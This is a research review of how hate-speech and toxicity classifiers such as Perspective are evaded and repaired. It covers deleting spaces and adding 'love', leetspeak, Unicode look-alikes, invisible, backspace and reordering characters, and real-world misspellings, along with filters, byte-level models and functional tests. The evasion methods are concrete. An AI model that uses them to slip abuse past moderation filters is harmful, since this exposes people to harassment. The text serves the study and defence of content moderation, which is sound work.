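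Gröndahl and colleagues combined two of their edits into the attack that gave the paper its title, *All You Need is "Love"*. A program deletes all the spaces and adds the word "love", so "I hate you" becomes "Ihateyou love". Once the spaces are gone, a word model's decision depends on how it scores the placeholder for unknown words, which an attacker can't know in advance. The added "love" is meant to push that decision towards harmless.

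All five word models fell to an F1 of 0.00 or 0.01, and the two character models to 0.52 and 0.55. The paper labels these figures as macro averages, but Pajola's thesis labels them as F1 on hateful text, which must be right, since the harmless texts were unaltered. The word "love" contributed very little, despite the paper's title, because removing the spaces had already brought the word models to 0.00 or 0.01 and the character models to 0.54 and 0.56.

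The researchers then retested Perspective on the nine phrases from 2017. In their normal spelling, the phrases now scored between 0.88 and 0.99. With the 2017 edits, which had brought them all to 0.20 or below, they scored between 0.38 and 0.94, averaging 0.72. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged eight of the nine edited phrases. At 0.8, the default in the Talk comment system, it would have flagged only three.

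Aalto University's *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for love*, a press statement on the study, says that Perspective had become resilient to simple typos. Nine phrases are weak evidence for this, especially since Jigsaw could have read them in a paper published over a year earlier. Jigsaw may have trained the model to handle misspellings in general, or it may have added these particular ones to the training data. Testing new misspellings of the same words would have helped to tell which.

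The new attack worked on all nine phrases. Eight scored 0.35 or 0.37 and one scored 0.15, all below 0.40, where Perspective's label was "unlikely to be considered toxic". Perspective had given most unknown words 34 percent in 2017, so near-identical scores for such different sentences are what one would expect if each joined-up sentence became a placeholder. The Aalto University researchers concluded that the model was word-based. That is a reasonable inference, but they don't report scores for the joined-up phrases without "love", which would have shown how much the extra word mattered.

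### Swear words and unfamiliar data

The classifiers also made many mistakes on texts that nobody had disguised. Gröndahl and colleagues gave five of the two-class models tweets that human raters had judged offensive but not hateful. Four labelled 60 to 77 percent of them as hateful. The fifth, a CNN+GRU whose training data had only 414 hateful tweets, mislabelled 11 percent, but it was no better at telling hateful tweets from merely offensive ones. On average, over 40 percent of the words in each tweet were outside its vocabulary, and it treated unknown words as a sign of harmless text.

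Perspective had a similar problem with swearing. "I love you" scored 0.02, and adding a common swear word before "love" raised the score to 0.77. The same word raised "I am so tired" from 0.06 to 0.85 and "Food is amazing" from 0.02 to 0.68. Jigsaw's definition requires that a comment be likely to drive people out of the conversation as well as rude, and enthusiastic praise of food is unlikely to do that. One could still argue that Perspective was right to react to the swearing, because it measures rudeness and not hatred.

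These false alarms complicate the researchers' advice. The researchers recommend methods that look only for hateful words, because padding doesn't affect those methods. They also recommend experimenting with methods that disregard swear words on their own, because so many harmless texts contain them. A site could do both with a list of words that are nearly always hateful, but many insulting words also have harmless uses, and writers can always choose an insult that isn't on the list.

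A classifier can also fail to recognize an insult because its training data came from a different source. Pajola found a sexist insult that was common in the Twitter data but appeared in only eight of the Wikipedia training comments. None of its characteristic letter sequences were in the top 10,000, and the character-based logistic regression gave an 83 percent probability of being harmless to a plain sentence that called someone the word without disguising it.

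Gröndahl and colleagues measured this problem by testing six two-class models on datasets they were not trained on. The macro-averaged F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 on the models' own data, but from 0.11 to 0.51 on the other datasets. According to Pajola's thesis, a program that calls every text harmless gets between 0.41 and 0.49, depending on the dataset. Of the 18 tests on other datasets, 12 scored below that program.

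Every model trained on tweets scored puzzlingly low on the Wikipedia comments, between 0.11 and 0.23. Only about 12 percent of those comments contain an attack, so flagging everything would give a macro-averaged F1 of about 0.11. Either some of the models flagged nearly every comment or the evaluation had an error, such as swapped labels. The researchers don't break these errors down. The other transfers are poor enough to support their conclusion without the Wikipedia figures.

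They suggest that the datasets share too few of the words that matter and that their creators meant different things by hate. A tweet can be sexist without attacking anyone personally, and personal attacks on Wikipedia editors don't have to involve racism or sexism. If the second explanation is right, some of the apparent errors are disagreements about labels, and a larger model can't fix all of them because no model can match two sets of labels that contradict each other.

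*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) nevertheless found that classifiers built on larger language models did better on unfamiliar datasets. But *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes progress towards hate-speech models that work in new domains as limited, and *PersonaHate* (2026) calls poor transfer a common failure. *PersonaHate* trained classifiers on artificial examples of hate speech and tested them on four existing datasets. One classifier, built on the language model DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 of 0.90 on one dataset and 0.71 on another.

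## Repairs for disguised spelling, from spell-checkers to byte-level models

In the 2018 study, adversarial training restored most of the performance that the classifiers had lost to misspelling, but the same program had produced both the training examples and the attacks. Developers can instead correct the spelling in each comment before scoring it, or build a classifier that handles odd spelling itself. Correcting the spelling first is easier for a site that uses someone else's classifier, as Perspective's customers did, but the filter can choose the wrong word, as with the surname Moran.

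### Searching for disguised words

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, tried the cleaning approach on Perspective. Their filter searches each comment for rude terms from a list, allowing for similar-looking symbols, repeated letters, and dots, commas or spaces inside a word. When it finds "!d10ts", it substitutes "idiots" and passes the corrected comment to Perspective.

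They tested the filter on 24 comments from Perspective's website with scores above 0.6. A program made 1,000 disguised versions of each comment at a weaker setting, altering about half the characters in the rude terms, and another 1,000 at a stronger setting, altering nearly all of them. Without the filter, the average score was below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the weaker setting and 22 at the stronger. With the filter, the average came within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the weaker setting and 20 at the stronger. The largest shortfall was 0.26, and no average fell below 0.7. The filter roughly doubled processing time.

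This is close to a complete repair, but the test was easy. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano compiled the list of 23 terms by scoring every word of the same 24 comments with Perspective and keeping those above 50 percent, so it was unlikely to miss any insult in the test. A real site would need a list of every insult in use. The disguises also followed a scheme from Rojas-Galeano's earlier work, which produced the filter too. The filter didn't cover swapped letters, as in "stuipd", or letters made of several symbols, which the researchers left for later work.

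They didn't run this filter on harmless comments, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Ignoring spaces risks false alarms. For example, "The law fulfils its purpose" contains "awful", one of the 23 terms, split by a space, so a filter that also ignored word boundaries would flag it.

A second filter reduced false alarms on negated insults by deleting phrases such as "not idiots". The score for "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" fell from 86 percent to 25 percent when the filter removed the last two words. Most of the 24 negated comments scored below 50 percent afterward. But a negated insult isn't always harmless. The filter would change "If you're not an idiot, who is?" to "If you're, who is?", hiding the insult from Perspective.

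### Look-alike letters

The filter's table of similar symbols covered only the characters on an ordinary English keyboard. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has well over 100,000, and many of them resemble Latin letters. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) wrote a program called VIPER that replaces each character in a text, with probability p, with a similar one. The easy version only adds an accent to the letter. The harder version picks from up to 20 characters whose Unicode descriptions refer to the same letter, including raised letters and some from other alphabets.

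People could still read most of the altered text. Six readers tried to write out the original sentences, and even with 80 percent of the characters replaced, they got at least 93 percent of them right on average. The toxicity classifier held up better than the other language tools in the study, losing 30 percent of its AUC-ROC only when VIPER replaced 90 percent of the characters. That is a larger loss than it sounds, because an AUC-ROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier that started at 0.95 would fall to 0.67, more than halfway to 0.5.

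VIPER also makes most of its edits to words that don't matter. When it replaced one character in ten, 24.1 percent of the toxic comments got a lower total score across six categories of toxicity. In 55 percent of these cases, it had happened to alter one of 20 offensive words that the researchers had listed by hand. A lower score may still be above a threshold, but in one comment a few accents cut the total from 3.29 to 0.11. Someone who altered only the insults would presumably succeed more often.

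The simplest repair that Eger and colleagues tried replaces every character outside the English alphabet and punctuation with the English character that looks most like it. To compare two characters, a program draws each one on a 24-by-24 grid and compares the brightness of each cell. The repair undid nearly all the damage from accents, and the comment that had dropped to 0.11 went back up to 3.57. It is less reliable when a letter's size or shape has changed, because the closest match may be a different letter. In a second comment, VIPER had put a small raised letter in the insult. The comment's total was 3.26 in normal spelling, 0.48 when disguised, and 0.40 after the repair.

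The researchers also trained classifiers on disguised text, with the brightness values as input so that similar-looking characters would start with similar numbers. Against the harder disguises, this combination did better than simple replacement on the other tasks but not on toxic comments.

Replacing unusual characters slightly lowered performance on undisguised English, which contains some foreign names and words. The damage would be much worse in other languages. The Spanish word "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus) without its tilde, so a comment about someone's age turns rude. Russian text would become meaningless Latin letters. A site therefore needs to know a comment's language before cleaning it, but heavy disguise can make the language hard to identify. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, disguised hateful tweets with look-alike letters. For some of the most heavily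 altered tweets, Perspective returned no score, only an error message that it needed more training data for "this language". If a site publishes unscored comments, users can easily evade its filter with extreme disguise.

### Characters that nobody sees

Some disguises leave no visible trace. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied four ways to change the stored text while the screen shows the same thing, or nearly the same:

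- Invisible characters have no width and can sit between any two letters.
- Look-alikes replace a letter with its twin from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a".
- Reordering characters change the direction in which the screen displays text. They exist for mixing languages such as Arabic and English, but they also let someone store the letters of an English word in the wrong order and display them in the right one.
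- Deletion characters, such as a backspace, erase the preceding letter from the screen but leave it in the stored text.

The sentence "You are a coward and a fool" scored 96.8 percent toxic in its normal form, but only 8.2 percent with extra letters and backspaces in the stored text. A genetic algorithm chose where to put them by trying many random edits, keeping those that increased the model's error most, and combining and varying them over several rounds. Boucher and colleagues attacked translation, sentiment analysis and other language tasks as well as toxicity detection, and found that three such edits were enough to break most of the models.

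An attacker doesn't need a search algorithm. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) put invisible characters into the negative words of hateful tweets, either one in the middle of the word or one between each pair of adjacent letters. Of 12 text services sold by Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 11 were vulnerable, eight of them strongly. Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you".

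A word-based model treats a word containing an invisible character like any other unknown word. A character-based model that discards unfamiliar characters would be left with the normal spelling, so the attack shouldn't affect it.

Invisible characters are also the easiest disguise to remove, because removing them requires no guess about what the writer meant. Pajola and Conti identified 24 of them, and their simple check of the input prevents the attack. The check could still damage some legitimate text, though the text would usually remain readable. Persian uses an invisible character to show where letters inside a word should not join, and some emoji, such as families, are several emoji linked by invisible joiners.

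Reordering and deletion characters take more care. If a filter just deletes the backspaces, the letters they were meant to erase stay in the word, and if it just deletes the reordering characters, the letters stay in the wrong order. The filter has to apply the effect of each character, as a screen would.

A site could handle all four disguises by turning each comment into an image and using optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text back from it. The classifier would then receive roughly what a person sees. This takes much more computation than deleting characters, and *When Vision Fails* (2023) reports that accents and other marks on letters substantially lower OCR's accuracy and are barely more noticeable than invisible characters. The same marks also fool toxicity classifiers directly. The accent filter that worked for Eger and colleagues might help, but a site would then need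 both filters, and the accent filter would damage text in many languages.

### Misspellings that people actually write

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues tested three filters together: one that removes accents, one that replaces look-alike characters, and a neural spell-checker called NeuSpell. They ran four attack programs against RoBERTa, a word-piece model similar to BERT that they had trained to detect toxic comments. The table gives the share of comments, correctly flagged before the attack, that each program got past the classifier.

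| Attack | No filter | Accents | Accents and look-alikes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER (accents) | 100% | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug (look-alikes) | 52% | 43% | 3% | 2% |
| TextBugger (imitated typos) | 77% | 72% | 74% | 68% |
| ANTHRO (misspellings from real comments) | 84% | 77% | 82% | 80% |

The accent and look-alike filters almost completely stopped the attacks they were meant for. VIPER's perfect score without a filter is specific to RoBERTa. The version of BERT in the study removes accents automatically, and VIPER got only 8 percent of toxic comments past it with no added filter. The spell-checker helped much less, lowering TextBugger's success rate by 14.7 percent and ANTHRO's by 7.5 percent, averaged over all the tests.

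To build their program, ANTHRO, the researchers collected 18 million sentences from nine datasets, many of them containing hate speech or other offensive text, and looked for different spellings of the same word. ANTHRO gives each word a code for how it sounds. It keeps the first letters, drops later vowels and replaces the other consonants with digits, using the same digit for similar ones, so "republican" and "republikan" get the same code. The program treats two spellings as the same word if they share a code and differ by one added, deleted or replaced letter. Looser settings allow more changes. The researchers extracted over 600,000 spellings.

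Spell-checkers do badly on these spellings because they mostly rely on common typing errors, whereas people who respell a word on purpose invent new forms by repeating letters ("diiirty"), adding hyphens ("de-pres-sion") or changing capitals ("DemocRATs"). A filter that converts "DemocRATs" to lower case or corrects it to "Democrats" removes the insult, which was in the capitals, so the classifier needs the original text for this kind of spelling.

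The same study offers some evidence about which disguises people use. Of about 19,000 disguised offensive words that VIPER generated, only 25 occurred in a collection of 34 million comments from news sites. The share found there was 7.1 percent for TextBugger and 55.7 percent for ANTHRO. ANTHRO takes its spellings from real comments, so its high share is less impressive. Still, filters seem to be best at handling the disguises that people rarely use. Accented spellings could become more common if more sites blocked ordinary misspellings, since anyone can insert accents with a ready-made program.

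### Restoring words from their context

A spell-checker that looks at one word at a time won't flag a disguise that is itself a normal word. People sometimes write "duck" for a swear word, for example, and only the rest of the sentence shows whether they mean the bird. To address this, *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2019) introduces a contextual denoising autoencoder (CDAE), a network trained to restore disguised words from their context.

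To build an attack first, the researchers used a simple classifier trained on 1.78 million comments to list the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity. For each word on the list, their program either scrambled the inner letters, replaced some letters with look-alikes or substituted a similarly spelled dictionary word. It also padded comments by repeating some of their harmless phrases at the end. To check that the abuse was still recognisable, the researchers had ten people rate 200 comments, with no one rating both versions of the same comment. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference in toxicity between the original and altered versions.

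The CDAE reads each word as a sequence of characters. During training, Kurita and colleagues altered 70 percent of the words in ordinary text and had the network predict the originals using the surrounding words. In use, it leaves the comment unchanged and passes its internal numbers for each word to a second network, which classifies the comment as toxic or not. If "duck" could be either the bird or a disguised swear word, the numbers can reflect that uncertainty, while a filter that rewrites the comment would have to choose one.

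The table compares it with BERT on Wikipedia comments. The figures are recall, the share of toxic comments that the model catches.

| Test comments | BERT | CDAE |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.914 | 0.894 |
| Disguised words | 0.608 | 0.642 |
| Padding | 0.882 | 0.810 |
| Disguised words and padding | 0.604 | 0.597 |
| The same, after adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.733 |
| Unaltered, after adversarial training | 0.904 | 0.912 |

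The CDAE's advantage on disguised words is small, considering that it was trained on the same kinds of edit. It still missed more than a third of the toxic comments. BERT did better on padding, and the two models had almost the same recall when both edits were combined. On a second dataset, of tweets, the combined edits cut BERT's recall from 0.721 to 0.342 and the CDAE's from 0.742 to 0.388.

Adversarial training helped both models more than the CDAE's design did, but it made both somewhat worse on unaltered comments. BERT's F1 on these comments fell from 0.685 to 0.653, while its recall barely changed. The F1 formula implies that its precision (the share of flagged comments that were toxic) fell from about 55 percent to about 51 percent. The CDAE's precision fell by almost the same amount.

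Kurita and colleagues also averaged the two models' scores. Without adversarial training, this raised recall on the combined attack to 0.725, but F1 was slightly lower than for either model alone, so the extra catches came with many more false alarms. With adversarial training, recall rose to 0.799 and F1 to 0.628, both higher than for either model alone. Running two models takes more computation, but they made different mistakes, and an attacker would have to find a disguise that worked on both.

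### How the byte-level model reads a comment

Jigsaw's byte-level Perspective model has no separate cleaning stage, so it receives a disguised spelling such as "stup1d idea" unchanged. It learns how to group the bytes, using a method from an earlier model called Charformer. Lees and colleagues describe the method in detail.

1. **Bytes.** The model converts the comment into bytes and looks up a list of numbers for each one, 512 numbers long in the smaller version. It then mixes each list with those of the neighbouring bytes.

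2. **Candidate blocks.** It divides the bytes in four different ways, into blocks of one, two, three and four. For each block, it combines the lists of its bytes into a single list.

| Block size | First blocks | Block with the "1" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s · t · u · p · 1 · d | 1 |
| 2 | st · up · 1d | 1d |
| 3 | stu · p1d | p1d |
| 4 | stup · 1d i | 1d i |

3. **Block scores.** It multiplies the numbers in each block's list by learned weights and adds them up, which gives one score per block. A high score means that the block is a useful unit. Every byte now belongs to four blocks and has four scores. Suppose the scores for the "1" are 0, 1, 2 and 0, in the order of the table.

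4. **Softmax.** For each byte, it converts the four scores into shares that add up to 1. If p₁ to p₄ are the scores, the share of block size b is e^(p_b) / (e^(p₁) + e^(p₂) + e^(p₃) + e^(p₄)). The scores in the example give shares of 0.08, 0.22, 0.61 and 0.08, which add up to 1 before rounding.

5. **Weighted sum.** It multiplies the list of each block by its share and adds the results. The new list for the "1" is 0.08 × [1] + 0.22 × [1d] + 0.61 × [p1d] + 0.08 × [1d i], where the brackets stand for the lists of the blocks. Most of it comes from "p1d", but the other three blocks still contribute.

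6. **Downsampling.** It averages the lists of neighbouring positions in pairs, so that a comment of 512 bytes becomes a sequence of 256. This matters because the next part of the model, a transformer, compares every position with every other. Halving the length reduces the number of comparisons from 262,144 to 65,536.

The transformer then processes the shortened sequence and produces the toxicity score. Every step uses ordinary arithmetic, so training can adjust the block scores along with the rest of the model. If "p1d" helps identify insults, the model can learn to give it more weight. BERT can't adjust its word pieces this way because its developers fix them before training.

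A substitution leaves much of the word intact. Of the thirteen blocks that cover "stup1d", nine are the same as for "stupid". An insertion is harder to deal with because the blocks don't overlap. The dot in "st.upid" shifts every later letter by one place, so the pairs become "st", ".u", "pi" and "d" with whatever follows. Mixing neighbouring bytes in the first step should reduce the problem, since each byte's list then carries some information about the letters on either side, wherever the block boundaries fall.

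The model's training text also included many real misspellings. Lees and colleagues first trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, averaging 20 bytes, in general web pages and in a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then trained it on 38 million labelled comments. This training data, as well as the byte-level input, may have contributed to its better results on disguised text. The fairest comparison is therefore with a multilingual BERT model that they had trained on the same collection of comments and messages.

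### The test with random substitutions

For the test, Lees and colleagues wrote a dictionary of substitutes for every letter. An "a" could become "4", "@" or a slash and backslash resembling a capital A, and a vowel could also become an asterisk or disappear. They replaced each letter in the test comments of Civil Comments, a public English dataset, with a fixed probability, from 0 to 50 percent in steps of 10. They compared the smaller byte-level model with the existing Perspective API, multilingual BERT and mT5-small, a multilingual word-piece model from Google. None had extra training on disguised text.

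All four models did about equally well on the unaltered comments. At every alteration rate above 0, the byte-level model had the highest AUC-ROC, which is clear evidence for reading bytes, particularly as the BERT model had more than twice as many parameters (235 million against 102 million). But all four models declined as the rate went up, so reading bytes doesn't solve the problem on its own.

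Lees and colleagues then trained two of the models further on a version of Civil Comments with 30 percent of the letters replaced. The byte-level model recovered fully, to an AUC-ROC of 86.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. mT5-small reached 84.5, 2.1 points below its earlier score on unaltered text. The byte-level model's 1.5-point lead is small, and mT5-small recovered most of its loss with an ordinary word-piece vocabulary.

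The model probably learned less about disguises than the full recovery suggests. The earlier scores came from models that hadn't been trained on Civil Comments, so the extra training taught them both how this dataset's raters judge toxicity and how to interpret the substitutions. Training a third copy on unaltered Civil Comments would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

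Lees and colleagues say they didn't design the test as a realistic sample of attacks. Random substitution differs in several ways from what a determined person would do, and most of these differences make the test easier for the classifier. For example, a person would change every insult, while the program spreads its changes over the whole comment. At a substitution rate of 10 percent, a six-letter insult has a 53 percent chance of staying intact (0.9⁶), and a comment with two such insults has a 78 percent chance of keeping at least one intact.

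An adaptive attacker can also try repeatedly. If a random disguise gets past the classifier one time in ten, a test that makes one attempt per comment would measure an evasion rate of 10 percent. But someone who can see the score and makes 20 independent attempts has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one disguise that works, and can then reuse it. The figure of 86.0 also has the same limitation as the 2018 leetspeak results, because the same dictionary supplied the substitutions for both training and testing.

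In other respects the test may be too hard. A comment with half its letters replaced is barely readable, and few people would post one. The program also disguised the harmless comments, but real commenters have little reason to write "d1ct10nary". On a real site, a strange spelling is therefore some evidence that the writer is hiding something, and a classifier can use that evidence.

In two further tests, Lees and colleagues found that reading bytes helped with emoji but not with covert toxicity, meaning subtle slights with few or no rude words. On a set of 3,930 short statements about hateful uses of emoji, and after training on similar examples, the smaller byte-level model classified 90.0 percent correctly, compared with 86.0 percent for mT5-small. On covert toxicity, both byte-level models had an AUC-ROC of about 0.60, not far above guessing, and several word-piece models did equally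 poorly. These comments use normal spelling, so they contain no disguised words for a byte-level model to recover.

### What Jigsaw put into service

Jigsaw launched the larger byte-level model in Perspective on 9 December 2021 for ten new languages: Arabic, simplified Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English in Latin letters), Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Polish. Jigsaw kept the old models for English and the other languages that Perspective already supported, but developers could try the new model on English through a separate experimental score.

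The choice of languages fits the results. On comments from Perspective's own traffic, the byte-level model had an AUC-ROC of 0.977 in English, slightly above the existing service's 0.974 but below multilingual BERT's 0.982. Its advantage was in other languages, such as Korean, where the larger version scored 0.916 and BERT 0.855. The case for switching English would have been stronger on disguised text than on this ordinary traffic.

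Lees and colleagues planned to move the remaining languages to the byte-level model gradually but gave no date, and it is unclear whether Jigsaw ever moved English. This matters for interpreting later results because nearly all the published attacks on Perspective are in English. For example, the rise in the score for "mothafuckers" between 2020 and 2023 could have come from the byte-level model or from ordinary retraining of the old one.

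Kahu and Ahuja's paper appeared in 2025, but its experiments were probably run in 2019, two years before the byte-level model went into service. It refers to a series of mail bombs sent in October 2018 as having happened "last year". The paper reports that its best attack got 86.8 percent of hateful text past detection, and that the misspellings from 2017 were by then receiving high scores.

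## Functional tests of missed abuse and false alarms

An F1 score or an evasion rate measures how often a classifier fails, but not which kinds of sentence it fails on. A functional test, an idea from software engineering, measures one ability at a time, such as recognising a misspelled slur, a negated insult, or abuse that someone quotes in order to condemn it. The tester writes many short cases that require that ability and counts how many the classifier gets right. The cases are most useful in pairs. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example that a detector should flag "I hate women" and pass "I hate pizza". Testing both sentences exposes a detector that flags every use of "hate" as well as one that never flags anything, because each gets one of the two wrong.

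### Building HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known set of such tests. The researchers first listed 59 abilities, drawing on earlier research and on interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that software flags people who quote abuse to object to it. The researchers then dropped abilities that require context from outside the text and those where people disagree about the right answer, such as judging hateful jokes. Of the 29 they kept, 18 involve hateful statements and 11 involve harmless statements that share words or phrasing with hateful ones.

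Most HateCheck cases come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which a program filled in with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five trained annotators labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed it and every other case from the same template, which left 3,728 cases. A classifier's errors on HateCheck are therefore hard to attribute to disagreement about what counts as hate, which was a problem with the datasets in the 2018 study.

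### Perspective on matched sentences

Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020, a year before Jigsaw launched the byte-level model. They used its "identity attack" score instead of its toxicity score, with a threshold of 0.5. Perspective classified 89.5 percent of the hateful cases correctly but only 48.2 percent of the harmless ones. A real site would see far fewer false alarms, because the researchers wrote these harmless cases to resemble hate.

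The table pairs hateful cases with similar harmless ones and gives the share that Perspective flagged.

| Ability | Hateful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 100% | 2% |
| Negation ("... lives do not matter" / "No ... deserves to die") | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Slurs (hateful / reclaimed by the group itself) | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| Calling a group scum / quoting this to condemn it | 98.6% | 84.4% |
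| Strong dislike of a group / praise of it | 98.6% | 46.0% |

Perspective handled swearing very well here. Its toxicity score had reacted strongly to harmless swearing in 2018, so the identity-attack score is evidently less sensitive to swear words. On negation, Perspective flagged hateful and harmless sentences at practically the same rate, so it couldn't tell them apart. It flagged reclaimed slurs more often than hateful ones. That comparison is less reliable because the two groups of cases contain different mixes of slurs, but Perspective flagged every reclaimed use of three of the five slurs.

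A result for one function can be misleading without the result for its counterpart. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, got 96.2 percent of the harmless negations right, compared with 3.8 percent for Perspective, but it hardly flagged anything and caught just 9 percent of the hateful cases.

Perspective did fairly well on disguised spelling. It caught 88.7 percent of hateful cases with swapped letters, 80.1 percent with two words run together, 74.3 percent with missing letters, 74.0 percent with spaces between letters and 68.2 percent with leetspeak. A BERT model trained on hateful tweets caught between 44 and 70 percent of the same cases. But Perspective flagged most kinds of undisguised hate over 95 percent of the time, so disguises did lower its detection rate.

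These figures probably overstate Perspective's ability to read misspellings. The disguises are mild. "Deathto all [group]" joins only two words, while the 2018 attack deleted every space in the comment. The group's name is also spelled normally, and Perspective flagged almost half of the sentences that praised a group, so the name alone may have triggered some of the detections. Disguising the name too would remove that cue. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a functional test rules out only one particular weakness.

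### Polite abuse and GPT-3

Text can be abusive without slurs or rude words. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) presented Selected Adversarial SemanticS (SASS), a set of 250 short examples they wrote to show what Perspective missed. It has ten categories of 25 examples each. Eight categories are abusive, one is neutral, and one, called "False Positive", contains harmless sentences likely to set off a false alarm, mostly because of swear words.

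They compared Perspective with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had no special training for this task, so they asked it whether each sentence was toxic. The zero-shot prompt included no labelled examples, the one-shot prompt included one, and the few-shot prompt included two. The human and Perspective columns below show average scores, while the GPT-3 columns show the share of sentences it called toxic, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

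| Category | Human score | Perspective score | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 40% | 69% |
| Classism | 0.79 | 0.19 | 21% | 54% |
| Exclusion | 0.84 | 0.23 | 12% | 64% |
| Gaslighting | 0.57 | 0.16 | 16% | 44% |
| Misogyny | 0.79 | 0.22 | 29% | 58% |
| Sarcasm | 0.67 | 0.34 | 8% | 32% |
| Sexual harassment | 0.80 | 0.22 | 16% | 32% |
| Stereotyping | 0.81 | 0.32 | 12% | 40% |
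| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0% | 28% |
| False Positive | 0.05 | 0.81 | 25% | 79% |

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective had an F1 of 0.08, while GPT-3 had 0.31 zero-shot, 0.19 one-shot and 0.61 few-shot. The test was biased against Perspective, because in each abusive category Piedras and colleagues kept 15 of the 25 examples only because Perspective had scored them below 0.5. That left at most 80 abusive examples for it to catch, out of 181 that humans had scored as toxic, so its recall could hardly have exceeded 44 percent. The published precision and recall imply that it caught about nine, which is poor even out of 80.

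The three researchers who wrote the examples also gave the human scores. They assumed a hostile context and a malicious writer, so they counted "You shouldn't think that way" as gaslighting, though in many conversations it would be ordinary disagreement or even kindness. A program that flagged every sentence would have had an F1 of 0.84 on this benchmark, well above the score of any system tested.

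GPT-3's recall rose from 0.19 with zero-shot prompting to 0.52 with few-shot prompting, but the share of neutral sentences it flagged also rose, from zero to 28 percent. Its rate in the False Positive category more than tripled. The two examples in the prompt seem to have made the model more likely to call sentences toxic, whether or not they also taught it anything about toxicity.

On 1,000 tweets from another benchmark, TweetEval, the few-shot GPT-3 led Perspective by only 0.52 to 0.48. This comparison was fairer because nobody had selected the tweets for Perspective's mistakes. Piedras and colleagues also assumed Perspective was running the byte-level model, but it may still have been running the older one for English. GPT-3 is long obsolete too, so SASS is now mainly of historical interest as an early sign that a general language model could compete with a specialised classifier.

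### Reversing the score of a negated insult

Alexiou and Mertoguno focused on negation, which Perspective handled worst in HateCheck. They took comments from Jigsaw's public test data and used a program to insert "not" before the most toxic words, producing sets of 382 and 418 sentences. Perspective passed 0.3 percent of each set, or about one sentence per set.

The paper calls these inserted negations an attack, which is confusing because the errors, as in the 2017 test, are false alarms. They harm people who write harmless comments and don't help anyone get abuse past the filter.

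Alexiou and Mertoguno's remedy is a set of rules wrapped around Perspective. The most successful simple version works as follows on one of the negated phrases from 2017, which Perspective scored at 0.80:

1. A grammar tool divides the comment into stretches that a "not" affects and stretches that it doesn't.
2. Perspective scores each stretch separately.
3. If a negated stretch scores above 0.5, the program subtracts its score from 1.
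4. The program averages the results, giving each stretch a weight equal to its share of the words.

| Stretch | Words | Perspective score | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening and it is | 7 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| not changing | 2 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| in our favor. If you think differently you are | 9 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| not an idiot | 3 | 0.932 | 0.068 |

The weighted average is about 0.09, though the paper gives 0.107, perhaps because it counts the words differently. On the two large sets, this version passed 82 and 87 percent of the sentences. A variant that estimated the weights by querying Perspective repeatedly passed 84 and 86 percent. Replacing negated words with their opposites passed only 37 to 42 percent, partly because many swear words have no opposite.

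The rise from 0.3 percent to more than 80 percent doesn't show that the wrapper can tell abuse from harmless text, because every sentence in both sets was harmless and a program that passed everything would have scored 100 percent. The paper reports no results on abusive comments, and the wrapper may miss some of them. In the climate example, averaging without step 3 lowers the score to about 0.2, so most of the improvement comes from diluting the insult and has little to do with logic. Dilution can also hide real abuse, which is the weakness that padding exploited in 2018. If an abusive stretch of four words scores 0.95 and the other 16 words of a comment score 0.05, the average is 0.23 and the abuse gets through.

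The labels are also questionable. Putting "not" before one or two words doesn't make a comment harmless if it contains other insults, and the paper describes a comment in which many highly toxic words remained.

Two other models, one combining an LSTM with a convolutional network and one built on BERT, appear only in the test on the nine phrases from 2017. They scored the first negated phrase at 0.75 and 0.81, and the wrapper lowered these scores to 0.03 and 0.07. But each model also failed to flag four of the nine original insults, so both were weak toxicity classifiers to begin with.

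The paper came out in February 2026 but doesn't give the dates of its Perspective queries. Some of its web references were last accessed in April 2022, so the Perspective scores probably come from around that time. They shouldn't count as evidence about Perspective in 2026.

### Group names, quoted abuse and reclaimed slurs since 2020

In August 2017 scores reprinted by Jiang and Vosoughi, Perspective gave "I am a man" a score of 0.20. Adding one word raised the score to 0.57 for "gay", 0.66 for "white" and 0.80 for "black". Jigsaw responded by giving harmless comments about such groups more weight in training. In HateCheck's later tests, Perspective flagged only 16 percent of neutral statements about a group, but it still wrongly flagged praise.

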